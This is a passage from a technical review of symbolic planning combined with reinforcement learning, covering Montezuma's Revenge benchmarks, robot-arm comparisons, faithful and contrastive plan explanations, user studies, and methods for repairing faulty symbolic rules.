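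Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber AI Labs introduced in 2019, went much further. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one, which it can do by restoring a saved state of the game, and explores from there. A later phase trains a network to reproduce the best runs even when the game includes some randomness. Without game-specific knowledge, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points, more than a hundred times what the first room is worth. With such knowledge, it averaged over 650,000.

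The added knowledge was mostly facts read off the screen, such as the avatar's position, its room and the keys it held. SDRL's fluents describe much the same facts, but here nobody had to write down how actions change them. In *Deep Abstract Q-Networks*, Roderick, Grimm and Tellex (2017) had already found that an expert-supplied state abstraction helped an agent outperform a plain DQN in this game. High scores therefore seem to depend heavily on a good description of the state, and they don't require causal laws.

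Go-Explore's scores are weaker evidence against SDRL than they appear. Go-Explore used far more play than SDRL's 1.5 million samples, and it relied on saving and restoring the game, which nobody can do with a robot in a kitchen. It also produces a recording of moves and a network, neither of which gives a person a plan to question. But SDRL has no results beyond the first room. At 13 subtasks a room, the 24 rooms of the first level would need 312 separate networks, and someone would have to list all the links.

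### Rules and learned skills on a robot arm

In robotics, the finished system is now often compared with *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system, BISON, with two VLAs and several other methods.

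Unlike SDRL, BISON learns its skills by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards, and it has no planner. It uses rules of the form "in this situation, with this goal, take this action", which it derives from the demonstrations and a supplied description of what each action requires and changes. But four of the systems compared with BISON combine a planner with the same kind of learned skills, so the experiment also covers designs closer to SDRL's.

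The tests used a simulated robot arm in eight environments based on MetaWorld, a standard set of manipulation tasks. In four of them the objects stay put unless the arm moves them, and in the other four they sometimes jump to new places. The training data for each environment consisted of 200 successful demonstrations with three objects. Chen and colleagues then tested each method for 300 episodes in each environment, on problems with one to ten objects.

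BISON succeeded in 79 per cent of episodes on average, ranging from 54 to 99 per cent across the environments. Neither VLA completed any task. That gap is hard to interpret because the VLAs worked from images and text, while every other method received processed information about the objects. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one of the VLAs on 2,500 episodes, but these came from the original, shorter tasks. The fine-tuned model could handle a single block only when the block and its goal lay in the area covered by that training.

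The methods that received processed information make a better comparison. These are their results for blocks that stay put:

| Method | Information about the task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | Objects' states, such as positions | 0% |
| Single network with facts | The same, plus symbolic facts | 33% |
| Planner with learned skills | The same, plus symbolic actions | Up to 99% |
| BISON | The same, plus symbolic actions | 99% |

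This comparison comes close to providing the controls missing from the SDRL experiment. Symbolic facts helped by themselves, and a description of the actions helped much more. But the second and third rows also differ in what the networks receive. The network that carries out a skill receives only the objects involved in the current action, while the single networks have to process all of them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from hiding irrelevant objects, as in RePReL.

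The planners did worse when the world was less predictable. Those that planned only once never succeeded in the factory environment with jumping objects. Replanning helped there, but not much in the Colour environments. None of the planners could deal with Gacha, where the agent doesn't know all the relevant facts in advance. SDRL's planner also needs a complete starting state, so it would probably have the same trouble. BISON succeeded in about 65 per cent of Gacha episodes. Its remaining failures often occurred when a skill drifted into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover.

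BISON also needed little computation to run. Its skill network has fewer than 33,000 parameters, compared with 450 million for the VLA, and extracting the rules takes milliseconds. The single networks took longer to train and run. Without the arm movements, BISON's rules solved problems with 10,000 blocks in a few seconds, while LAMA, a standard planner, had difficulty solving problems with a few hundred blocks in 100 seconds.

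These figures leave out the human work. BISON needs a list of predicates and actions, a *labelling function* that serves the same purpose as SDRL's grounding function, and a description of every visible object. Chen and colleagues also hand-coded a policy as the expert, so a person had already solved the tasks before learning began. They acknowledge that the approach depends on a useful abstraction, but they don't report how long any of this took to build.

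In Merler and colleagues' household experiment, planning did much worse than direct choice, but vision-language models had to infer the facts from images. In the BISON experiment, the labelling function could use the objects' states. The two results are compatible if planning helps only when the system can reliably determine which facts are true, although the experiments differ in many other ways.

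### A fairer test

A test of SDRL or a similar system could follow this protocol:

1. **Equalise the prior knowledge.** Every agent gets the same detector, subtasks, rewards and network design. The tester compares the planner with a learned order, a random order and a fixed plan, and counts all practice phases towards the number of samples.
2. **Report the hours.** The builders log the time they spend on rules, links and detectors, including debugging. The team behind the rival method gets the same number of hours to improve it, for example by adding rewards for intermediate steps.
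3. **Change the room and the rules.** After training, the tester moves the key, removes a ladder or makes the door require two keys, then records how many laws had to change and how many extra hours and samples the repair took. On their conference poster, Lyu and colleagues left transfer to future work. *Work-in-Progress*, a short paper on another planner-guided system for this game, reports better results than earlier hierarchical methods but describes its test of generalisation as unfinished.
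4. **Measure steps and whole plans.** The tester reports how often each sub-policy succeeds when it takes over from the previous one, and how often the whole plan succeeds from the start. Atari games are deterministic unless someone adds randomness, so a network can get a perfect score by memorising moves. Repeating the previous joystick move a quarter of the time would make this much harder.
5. **Run it often enough.** If all ten training runs succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Thirty successes out of thirty would raise that lower limit to about 90 per cent.

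## Explaining a plan to a person

Suppose someone watches SDRL open the door in the first room and asks about it. The quality of the answer they can get depends on whether it comes from the written rules, the learned values or a network.

### Questions about the first room

The rules explain why the avatar climbs down first. The door opens only for an avatar with the key, and every route from the middle platform to the key uses the lower right ladder, so every plan that opens the door starts with a climb down. A person can check this against the rules without knowing anything about the training.

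This answer relies on the list of links and the illustrative law about the door. With only the laws printed in the SDRL paper, part of the answer would have to come from the learned values.

"Why not pass the skull?" is harder to answer, because no rule forbids that route and it has the same number of steps. The two plans differ in their learned values. A reliable step that earns no points scores −10, but the step to the left of the skull scored −100 after its success ratio fell sharply. Both plans start and end in the same symbolic states, so once learning has settled, the plan past the skull is worth 90 less, entirely because of that step.

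That shows precisely which plan is better and which step failed, but not why the step failed. The network may have been unstable, as Lyu and colleagues think. The skull may have killed the avatar too often, or the detector may have missed the avatar's arrival. Any of these would produce the same −100. The history of the success ratio narrows down the causes a little, since a step that once worked 90 per cent of the time can't be impossible. But someone deciding whether to train for longer or write a rule about the skull would have to watch the game.

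The rules and values don't explain why the agent jumped at a particular place. According to the plan, the jump was meant to help the avatar reach the lower left ladder, but walking or waiting could have served the same purpose. The weights of a network determined the move at that moment, and no law or gain reward refers to single joystick moves.

Other questions about the room divide up in the same way:

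| Question | Where the answer lies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will it do after fetching the key? | The plan | Go to the lower left ladder |
| Why go back by the same ladder? | The learned values | No network learned the direct route from the key to the lower right ladder |
| Why not stop once it has the key? | The learned values | Opening the door earns another 300 points |
| Why not fetch the key in one jump? | The learned values | No network learned to do it reliably |
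| Would it cope with a faster skull? | Nowhere | No fluent describes the skull |

### When the answer is faithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it gives the real reasons for what the system did, not merely a plausible story. A symbolic plan provides a faithful explanation only if the symbols describe the scene correctly, each sub-policy does what its rule predicts and nothing else that matters, and the agent carries out the plan the person was shown.

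A faulty detector breaks the first condition, but a detector that works as designed can break it too. *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications* (Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara, 2025) describes robots that inspect equipment roughly on routine checks and closely in an emergency. The symbol `inspect_piping` can be true in both cases. An engineer who reads that the robot has inspected the piping may assume it was inspected closely when the robot only viewed it from across the room.

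They argue that a symbol for every viewpoint would be impractical, so they keep one symbol and give the robot a separate specification of what counts as inspected, such as the greatest distance from which it may read a meter. They did this to avoid retraining the policy whenever the standard changes. The specification would also improve an explanation, because "inspected from within one metre" is less ambiguous than "inspected".

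The second condition fails in the grid world with the door, which *TDM* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used to test a later version of SDRL. A move can have the effect that its rule predicts and still hit a bumper, which the rules don't mention. A planner that doesn't learn would explain its route by saying that no shorter one exists. This is true, but it leaves out any collisions with bumpers, which the robot's owner would most want to know about. The learning agent avoids the bumpers, but its only reason for a detour is a low number, which doesn't show that a bumper was the cause.

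SDRL's algorithm, as printed, can break the third condition. When the avatar runs out of moves on a subtask, the controller goes on to the next one without checking that the avatar is in the right place to start. If the avatar never got off the lower right ladder, the displayed plan would soon show the step "from the lower left ladder to the key", while the network for that step was choosing joystick moves for an avatar on the wrong ladder.

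The working program may have checked whether each step succeeded. If it didn't, and each of seven steps worked 90 per cent of the time, the displayed plan would be wrong at some point in about half of all runs. This would be easy to fix, because the grounding function can already identify the avatar's symbolic state after each attempt. A log of those states next to the plan would show where the two differed.

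### Why this and not that

People who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind, which researchers call the *foil*. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) cites psychological research finding that explanations are typically contrastive, meaning they explain why one thing happened rather than another. A planner is well suited to giving such explanations because it can work out what would have happened under the foil.

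In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the person's question becomes an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner solves the restricted problem, and the person compares the new plan with the old one. In the first room, with steps numbered from 0, two such questions would look like this in Clingo's language:

```
:- not move(key,0).
:- not move(ls,1).
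```

The first line represents the question "Why not go straight to the key?" by rejecting every plan that starts with any other move. No link leads from the platform to the key, so the solver finds no answer set, which means a rule must block the person's plan. To find out which rule, the system can run that plan step by step and report the first one that blocks it.

The second line is the question "Why not pass the skull?" This time the solver finds a seven-step plan, and comparing the totals shows the 90-point difference. For a fair comparison, the solver has to return the best plan that satisfies the constraint, whereas SDRL's usual search accepts any plan above a threshold.

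Sometimes the foil is just as good as the chosen plan. If both routes to the key were reliable, they would tie, and the agent would have chosen the ladder only because the solver happened to return it. To be honest, the agent would have to say so in its explanation, and it could then switch to the route the person prefers.

### Correcting the person's model

The foil often comes from a mistaken belief. A person who thinks the door is unlocked will wonder why the avatar doesn't walk straight to it, and a list of all 13 subtasks is a poor way to correct that belief. Chakraborti and colleagues treat explanation as *model reconciliation*, in which the system compares its rules with the person's and supplies the smallest correction that makes its plan look best to the person.

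M^R is the robot's model and M^H is the person's. Both contain the starting state, the goal, and each action's preconditions, effects and cost. The robot's plan π is the cheapest in M^R but not in M^H. An explanation is a set of changes to M^H, all taken from M^R. It is *complete* if π is the cheapest plan in the changed model. A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest complete explanation.

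As an example, let the goal be to open the door and let every reliable step cost 10. The person's model of the first room differs from the planner's in four ways:

- They think that the door opens without the key.
- They think that the jump from the lower right ladder to the key costs 10. The learned cost is 100.
- They don't know about the link from the lower right ladder to the spot left of the skull.
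- They don't know about the link from that spot to the key.

SDRL's seven-step plan costs 70. The next table shows what the person would expect after different corrections.

| Correction | Cheapest plan in the person's model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Straight to the door | 10 |
| The jump | Straight to the door | 10 |
| The door | Right ladder, jump to the key, left ladder, right ladder, platform, door | 60 |
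| The door and the jump | SDRL's plan | 70 |

The smallest complete explanation is therefore "the door needs the key, and the jump is unreliable". It can leave out the links past the skull, because SDRL's plan looks best to the person with or without them.

A simpler method would be to correct only beliefs about actions in the plan. Here, that would cover the door but not the jump, which isn't in the plan. The person would then accept that the plan works but still think its cost is 10 higher than it needs to be. The system could instead list all four differences, which would be complete but longer than necessary.

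Finding the smallest set can take a lot of computation. Four differences have only 16 combinations, but 20 have more than a million, and the system has to solve a planning problem for each combination it tests. Chakraborti and colleagues search the possible corrections one change at a time, starting with changes to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects. In the example, a person who has just learned about the door expects the avatar to jump, so the cost of the jump is an obvious correction to try next.

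A short explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further correction can undo it. In their example of one that can be undone, a robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The robot plans to pick up a block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. For someone who knows none of this, "driving requires a tucked arm" is enough to justify the plan. If they later learn that driving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan seems to lack a step. The robot could have prevented this by mentioning at the start that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

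A plan may also have more than one smallest explanation. According to the 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, people value some corrections more than others even when they are equivalent under the theory.

The method requires a model of what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that this model is available in PDDL and that the person can plan as well as the machine. A bystander's beliefs aren't written in PDDL, so a real system would have to guess them from questions and behaviour. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation as an update to the person's model that makes the robot's best plan the best plan in that model too.

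The corrections also go only from the robot to the person. For example, the printed law in PEORL lets the agent push the door open only from the far side. A planner with that law would choose a route around the door, and if a person objected that the door opens from the near side, the smallest correction would replace their true belief with the planner's false one. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that the person might argue back and get the robot's model changed, but their method doesn't cover this.

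### Fitting symbols to an opaque agent

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) leave the agent unchanged and add symbols afterwards. The person first lists concepts that seem relevant, such as being on a ladder or having a skull to the left. A classifier learns to recognise each concept from examples. The person then proposes an alternative plan, called a foil, and the system runs it in the game.

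In one example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent jumps over the skull, and the person asks why it didn't just walk left. In the game, walking left fails. The system samples other situations in which the same move works and discards any concept that is sometimes absent from them. The remaining concept was present whenever the move worked and missing when it failed. The system then explains that moving left requires there to be no skull on the left.

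If the foil works but costs more, the system looks for concepts that explain the higher cost. In a modified version of the game, the avatar can attack the skull, and the explanation is that attacking when the skull is on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

The system also calculates how confident it should be. Each time the move works and the concept is present, the odds that the concept is a precondition change as follows:

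```
new odds = old odds / p
```

Here `p` is the share of all situations in which the concept is present. If the concept is present half the time, ten such observations multiply the odds by about 1,000. If it is present 99 per cent of the time, they raise the odds by only about 10 per cent, because the concept would probably have been there anyway. This formula assumes a perfect classifier, but the full method allows for errors.

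The researchers tested four foils from two screens of the game, with ten concepts for each screen. The system found the correct precondition every time. In one case its confidence was only 51 per cent because the concept was so common, but it had ruled out all the other concepts after around 100 samples. If the system rules out every concept, it reports that the person's list is incomplete, which is more useful than a made-up reason.

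### Tests with people

The 2021 TDM paper is about trust but, like the SDRL paper, reports no test with people. Lyu and colleagues propose a *trust score*, which they first define as the average success ratio of the plan's subtasks, provided that the plan is interpretable enough. They have no formula for measuring interpretability, so they rely on the symbols to make the plan interpretable.

The average success rate of a plan's steps is a poor guide to whether the plan will work. If six of seven steps always succeed and the seventh never does, the average is 86 per cent and the plan always fails. TDM's algorithm actually uses SDRL's plan quality as its trust score. This avoids the problem because a failing step gets a large penalty, but it makes the trust score depend on reward. When deliveries earn too little, the taxi plan with the highest trust score is the one that leaves the passenger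 behind.

The paper also gives the researchers' own ratings for descriptive explanation, persuasive explanation and robustness, with TDM "strong" and hDQN "weak" on all three. The researchers warn that interpretability can lead people to trust unreliable agents, and they suggest that their score will reduce this risk. An experiment could test this by showing people good and bad plans, with and without the score.

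Researchers have run such tests on model reconciliation. A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had made the human commander's map out of date. In the first study, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. Most of the explanations from the 12 people who weren't told to be brief listed every difference. Another ten people had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently produce such explanations, but they don't seem to prefer them unless they have a reason to be brief.

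In the second study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. The researchers report that people who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged correctly. But there was no group without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. However, every plan could be carried out, so the study didn't test whether explanations would make people trust a broken plan.

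Sometimes the robot instead chose the plan that looked best on the commander's map, which avoids the need to explain. These plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best plan, which needed an average of 2.5 corrections. About a third of the time, participants still asked for an explanation of the plan that looked best on the map. People find it hard to work out the best route even when their map is right, but the method assumes they plan as well as the machine.

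Sreedharan and colleagues ran two kinds of test with graduate students. In one, students chose between a symbolic explanation and a shorter statement of which action had failed or what each action cost. They chose the symbolic explanation 19 of 20 times when it gave a missing precondition and 16 of 20 times when it gave a cost, but rated the explanations they chose only 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5 on average for completeness.

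The other test measured students' performance in a version of *Sokoban*, a box-pushing game. In this version, they had to turn on a switch before they could push boxes. When they tried an impossible move, one group saw the missing precondition and the other saw a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of the screen that matter most to an agent.

| Explanation | Participants | Average time | Average steps |
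|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

The p-values were 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps. These imply effects of roughly 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations, which are fairly large. The analysis left out 12 of the 60 responses because those participants hadn't reported looking at the explanation. It isn't surprising that people finish sooner when they read that the switch must be on than when they see the switch highlighted. The test shows that symbols are a good way to teach someone a rule of the game, but not that they help people predict or supervise an agent.

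More recently, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can identify an agent's goal from explanations in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained *Ms. Pac-Man* agents with four goals, one of which was to lose lives. They then showed 100 participants four types of explanation and asked which goal the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

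| What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| A video from a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map | 22.5% |

The result for expected rewards came mostly from the agent that was trying to lose lives. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the sign alone. This is a reason to be cautious about explaining SDRL by displaying its gain rewards.

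Participants were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with how often they were right. With the sentence about the next action, they were less accurate when they felt more confident. Lyu and colleagues expect readers to understand SDRL's figures easily, but that needs to be tested, and a questionnaire about how clear the figures seem wouldn't be enough.

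Of the four explanations, the two that described what the agent would do or what reward it would get later did better than the two about its next action. This is mildly encouraging for symbolic plans, which also describe the future, although none of the four explanations was a symbolic plan. Researchers could use the same design to test SDRL by training several agents with different rewards, showing people only the plans, and asking them what each agent's goal was.

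In the recent work closest to such a test, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) study teams of agents. They use a diagram to summarize the order in which agents complete their tasks. Their method uses many such diagrams to answer questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. When the order of two tasks is unclear, the answer uses "may" instead of "must". In two user studies, the summaries and explanations significantly improved people's accuracy in answering questions about the agents, and their ratings of understanding and satisfaction.

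### Rules that drive the agent and symbols added later

In SDRL, a law that forbids a move also removes that move from the planner's options, so the explanation gives the actual cause of the choice as long as the three conditions for faithfulness hold. Sreedharan and colleagues' explanation about the skull, by contrast, states a fact about the game. Walking left would have failed, but the network may have jumped for another reason, or from a learned response that happened to work. They assume that the agent's decisions are sound, and an agent that succeeded by luck would get the same explanation.

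Deriving symbols from observed behaviour can also make an agent's habit look like a requirement. Suppose an agent fetches the key by the lower left ladder in every recorded run. A method like that of Boggess and colleagues could treat visiting the ladder as a prerequisite for getting the key. SDRL's links include a second route, so a person reading them can tell that the ladder was optional.

Adding symbols later has advantages, though. It works for any agent whose world the researchers can sample, and it lets people choose their own words. Six people supplied 25 concepts for one version of *Sokoban*, and seven people supplied 38 for another. A bad concept harms only the explanation, whereas a bad rule in SDRL can leave the agent without a plan. The main obstacle is the sampling, which is easy in a game but slow and possibly dangerous with a robot.

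People can also use the later method, but not SDRL's rules, to answer the question about the skull, because they can add "skull on the left" to the list at any time. A system could use both. The planner's rules would explain the order of the steps. When a subtask fails, someone could sample the game around the point of failure and look for a missing condition. If they found one, it would explain the −100 and give the author of the rules a candidate for a new law. If the move turned out to be possible, the network would more likely be at fault.

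## Finding and repairing wrong or missing rules

Two papers directly dispute Lyu and colleagues' view that an accurate model is "neither necessary nor useful". Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, argue that SDRL and similar systems need a correct and complete model, though this requirement is sometimes unstated, and that they fail without one. Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALAR*, likewise list SDRL and PEORL among methods that assume "fixed, high-fidelity symbolic models".

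SDRL can drop a step that the rules allow, but it can't add one that the rules leave out.

### What pruning catches and what it misses

Surplus steps, like the three subtasks that no network learned in the first room, only waste some training. A missing precondition can be harmless too. SDRL managed without a rule that the door needs the key, because its rules already had a fluent for the key and steps for fetching it. But if the door needed two keys and the rules included only one, the avatar would arrive with one key and earn nothing. The planner would then drop that trip, and because no other plan would open the door, SDRL would end up with only the 100 points from the first key.

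A missing step has the same result. If the author had forgotten the link from the lower left ladder to the key, the only way to the key would have been past the skull, where the sub-policy collapsed.

Rules with wrong effects are worse, because pruning then removes good steps. If a rule lists an effect that never happens, no attempt counts as a success, even if the network does exactly what the rule's writer intended.

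If the rules lack a fluent that distinguishes two situations, a step has the same gain reward in both. A step that works in one situation and fails in the other therefore looks mediocre in both.

### A key, a battery and a door

Guan and colleagues illustrate these errors with a household robot that has to reach a spot in a locked room. It must pick up a red key, recharge at a dock and open the door. The person writing the rules doesn't know that the house has several keys and only the red one fits. They also don't know that this robot's battery runs down, so the rules have no fluent for it. Finally, they expect the door to stay open behind the robot, but it closes by itself.

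The door alone is enough to make a system fail if it takes the rules literally. Under the rules, the robot should be in the room with the door ajar after going through it. But the door is never ajar once the robot is inside, so the subtask never ends.

The battery causes a more misleading failure. The robot learns to open the door every time, but it arrives with no charge left and can't move again. The step that opens the door gets a perfect success ratio and the step after it gets the penalty, so someone reading the ratios would look for the fault in the wrong place.

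The effect of the mistake about the key depends on how the author wrote the rules. One of the models that Guan and colleagues print has a separate fluent for which key the robot is holding. With that fluent, SDRL could train "open the door" separately for each key and drop every version except the one for the red key, the only one that works. If the rules had only a fluent for having some key, the robot would probably take the nearest one, and the planner could not specify a different one.

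### Getting by with wrong rules

Guan and colleagues' method, ASGRL, leaves the rules as they are but relies on less of their content. It first finds the *landmarks*, which are facts that must become true in every plan the rules allow, and the order in which they must become true. For example, the robot must have a key before the door is open, and the door must be open before the robot is in the room. ASGRL then uses only the goal and the landmarks that are preconditions. "The door is ajar" isn't a precondition of anything, so ASGRL ignores it, along with the mistake about the door.

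The method then trains several policies for each landmark and rewards them for ending in different situations:

```
reward = 1 + α · log p(z | s)    if the landmark holds in s
reward = 0                       otherwise
```

Here `z` is the policy in use, `s` is the situation in which it ends, and `p(z | s)` is the probability that an arrival in `s` came from that policy. The constant `α` is small enough to keep the reward for reaching the landmark above zero.

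Suppose two policies are learning to open the door, and `α` is 0.5. If both arrive with a flat battery, each accounts for half the arrivals in that situation and gets a reward of about 0.65. If one visits the charging dock first, they end in different situations and each gets a reward of 1. The reward therefore pushes one policy towards charging, although no rule mentions a battery.

A meta-controller learns which policy to use for each landmark. It learns mainly from whether the robot reaches the final goal, although in practice Guan and colleagues also give it a point for each landmark the robot reaches.

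They also define how wrong the rules may be. A model is a *minimally viable task representation* if it meets two conditions:

- The goal, as the rules describe it, holds only in situations that really are goals.
- In at least one real run that reaches the goal, facts become true in the order that one of the symbolic plans gives.

The household rules pass despite their three mistakes. Rules that let the robot pick up the key only after opening the door would fail, because no real run has that order. When the conditions hold, the landmarks are a sound guide to at least one solution. But an author can't check the second condition without already knowing a solution, so that condition is little use as a test before training.

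Guan and colleagues tested ASGRL in the household, a Minecraft-like world, and a modified room from *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the household, they used two sets of faulty rules. One included charging but not the fact that only one key fits. The other had only two actions and omitted keys and charging. In the Minecraft-like world, the agent had to build a ladder, and the rules didn't mention that this takes several pieces of wood.

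The modified room is the test most similar to SDRL's own. Its door needs two keys, one of them hidden in a rock. The ladder breaks after one use, and a tube leads down but not up. The rules, which an expert on the original game might have written, include none of this. The avatar has to go down by the tube and save the ladder for the way back. ASGRL learned to go down by either route and to leave with one key or both, so the right combination was available to the meta-controller.

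Over ten training runs, ASGRL solved every task with a high success rate. In a version of the modified room where the agent saw only images, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time. All four alternatives failed: a learner that followed the plan step by step, one that had the landmarks but a single policy for each, one that got bonus rewards for reaching landmarks, and ordinary Q-learning. With correct and complete rules, the first two also succeeded every time, so the errors in the rules seem to explain their failures.

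The learner that followed the plan was modelled on PEORL and on Illanes and colleagues' method. The comparison did not include SDRL, so the claim that it would fail on these tasks is an inference from its design, though a reasonable one for the door and the battery.

Rewarding variety requires much more learning when the world has many irrelevant details. Ten yes-or-no details, such as whether a lamp is on, make 1,024 situations in which the door is open, and the method rewards the robot for reaching each one. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that learning could become intractable. Their method also doesn't correct the rules. If the robot visits the dock under the smaller household model, its plan doesn't include charging, and someone who asks why it went there won't find the reason in the rules.

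### Correcting rules from successful runs

SCALAR does change the rules. It works in *Craftax*, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights. A language model writes the first version of the rules from the game's tutorial, but the method of correction doesn't depend on who wrote them. The loop runs as follows:

1. The language model (GPT-5) proposes skills. For each one it lists the preconditions, the effects and the materials the skill uses up, and it writes code that rewards progress and detects completion.
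2. A filter discards any skill whose preconditions are out of reach, or whose effects other skills already achieve. For collecting a diamond, 8 of 12 proposals survived.
3. A planner chains together trained skills to reach the preconditions of the next skill, and reinforcement learning trains that skill from there.
4. After the first successes, the language model compares ten successful runs with the rule and corrects it. If the rule changes, the skill starts its training again.
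5. If a skill succeeds less than 2 per cent of the time, the language model reads failed runs instead and adds preconditions that seem to be missing.

The language model works only between training runs, so it adds little to the cost. Zabounidis and colleagues spent $2.83 on it across all their experiments. Training for a billion frames took about an hour on one graphics processor.

The language model receives whole runs because the start and end alone can be misleading. Suppose an iron pickaxe takes three pieces of iron, but the rule requires only two. The planner delivers two, and most attempts fail. Occasionally a third piece lies nearby, and the agent picks it up and succeeds. Comparing only the start and end of that run would suggest that two pieces were enough, but the full run shows the agent collecting the third.

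Most of the corrections for the diamond task concerned quantities. The first rules had the agent collect 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, when 9 wood, 5 stone and 1 iron were enough. Zabounidis and colleagues trace these overestimates to Minecraft, where an iron pickaxe takes 3 iron. People also make such mistakes. In an example in the paper, 7 wood is supposed to cover a table (4), a wooden pickaxe (3) and a stone pickaxe (2), which together need 9.

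Correction can also supply something that the tutorial left out. To eat a plant, the agent has to wait about 600 steps for it to ripen, and it will die in the meantime unless it eats, drinks and sleeps. With correction the agent succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time, and without it never. (The text of the paper gives 92.6 per cent, but the table of results gives 91.7.)

With only ten successful runs, the language model could mistake an irrelevant condition for a requirement. A condition that holds 80 per cent of the time will be present in all ten runs about one time in nine. The model is also instructed to keep any tool that a rule requires unless a run proves that the agent could do without it, which protects unnecessary rules as well as good ones.

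### When a recipe changes

Zabounidis and colleagues then changed one recipe at a time to test how well the system performed when its rules had become wrong. The figures are success rates for collecting a diamond. "No rules" is PPO, a standard method that trains a single network on the whole game.

| Change | No rules | SCALAR without correction | SCALAR with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
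| Iron pickaxe takes 2 iron | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe takes 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Iron sword takes 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| Table takes 3 wood instead of 2 | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |

The last row shows most clearly how much damage a wrong rule can do. When the table needed one more piece of wood than the rule stated, SCALAR's success rate fell from 88.1 per cent to 0.7, while that of the agent without rules hardly changed. Every later tool depends on the table, so an error in this rule blocks them all. An agent with no rule about wood can keep collecting it until it has enough. Correcting the rule brought SCALAR's success rate back to 86.7 per cent.

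The new sword recipe is a useful control because it shouldn't affect diamond collection, which doesn't require a sword. SCALAR performed about as well as before, whether or not it could correct its rules. The agent without rules fell to 3.1 per cent. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but this agent earns rewards for every achievement in the game, so it may have used its iron on swords.

These changes affect only amounts and leave the structure of the rules intact. Wood still makes a table, and a pickaxe still requires a table. Zabounidis and colleagues leave open whether SCALAR could recover if that structure were wrong. Craftax is also a favourable place to start, because a language model's training data includes a great deal about games like it.

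### What correction contributed

Zabounidis and colleagues tested which parts of SCALAR mattered by removing two of them in turn. The first was a shortcut that saves the game when a skill's preconditions hold, so that most practice can start from that point. The second was rule correction. The bottom row gives the best result on each task among six learners that had no rules.

| System | Eat plant | Collect diamond | Enter dungeon | Unlock ladder to mines | Enter mines |
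|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALAR | 91.7% | 88.2% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 9.1% |
| Without saved games | 90.7% | 88.2% | 58.9% | 11.5% | 1.3% |
| Without saved games or correction | 0.0% | 67.3% | 22.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Best without rules | 55.3% | 46.9% | 96.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Correction accounts for the whole difference on the plant and about 21 points on the diamond. Each row of the table removes one more part than the row before. For the mines, removing the saved games lowered success from 9.1 per cent to 1.3, and removing correction as well lowered it to 0. The table therefore doesn't support the claim in the text that losing correction caused the whole fall from 9 per cent to 0.

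A robot can't save and restore the world, but SCALAR may not need saved games. Without them, a version with a *transformer*, a network with a memory of earlier observations, entered the mines 8.2 per cent of the time. It did less well on other tasks. It never ate a plant, for reasons that Zabounidis and colleagues couldn't identify, and it collected a diamond in only 45.0 per cent of episodes, although their appendix describes the two versions as similar on that task.

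Learners without rules were much better than SCALAR at entering the dungeon. With the simpler kind of network, SCALAR reached 58.4 per cent, 28 points behind a learner without rules at 86.6. Both scores were higher with a transformer, and the gap was smaller, at 11 points (85.2 per cent for SCALAR against 96.5).

The cause is that SCALAR didn't train the agent to fight. It trained only the listed prerequisites, and fighting isn't one because an agent can enter the dungeon without having fought anything. The other learners earned rewards for defeating zombies and skeletons on the surface, and what they learned helped them survive underground. Correcting SCALAR's rules wouldn't reveal this omission, because they were already correct about what was necessary. A successful run doesn't show that fighting is useful if the agent succeeded without it.

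The same narrow focus helped deeper in the game. An agent must kill eight orcs before it can enter the mines. SCALAR practised killing orcs as a separate skill, whereas none of the learners without rules ever got in.

### Repairs that begin with a failure

SCALAR usually needs a success before it can correct a rule. Other systems start from the moment when a plan breaks down.

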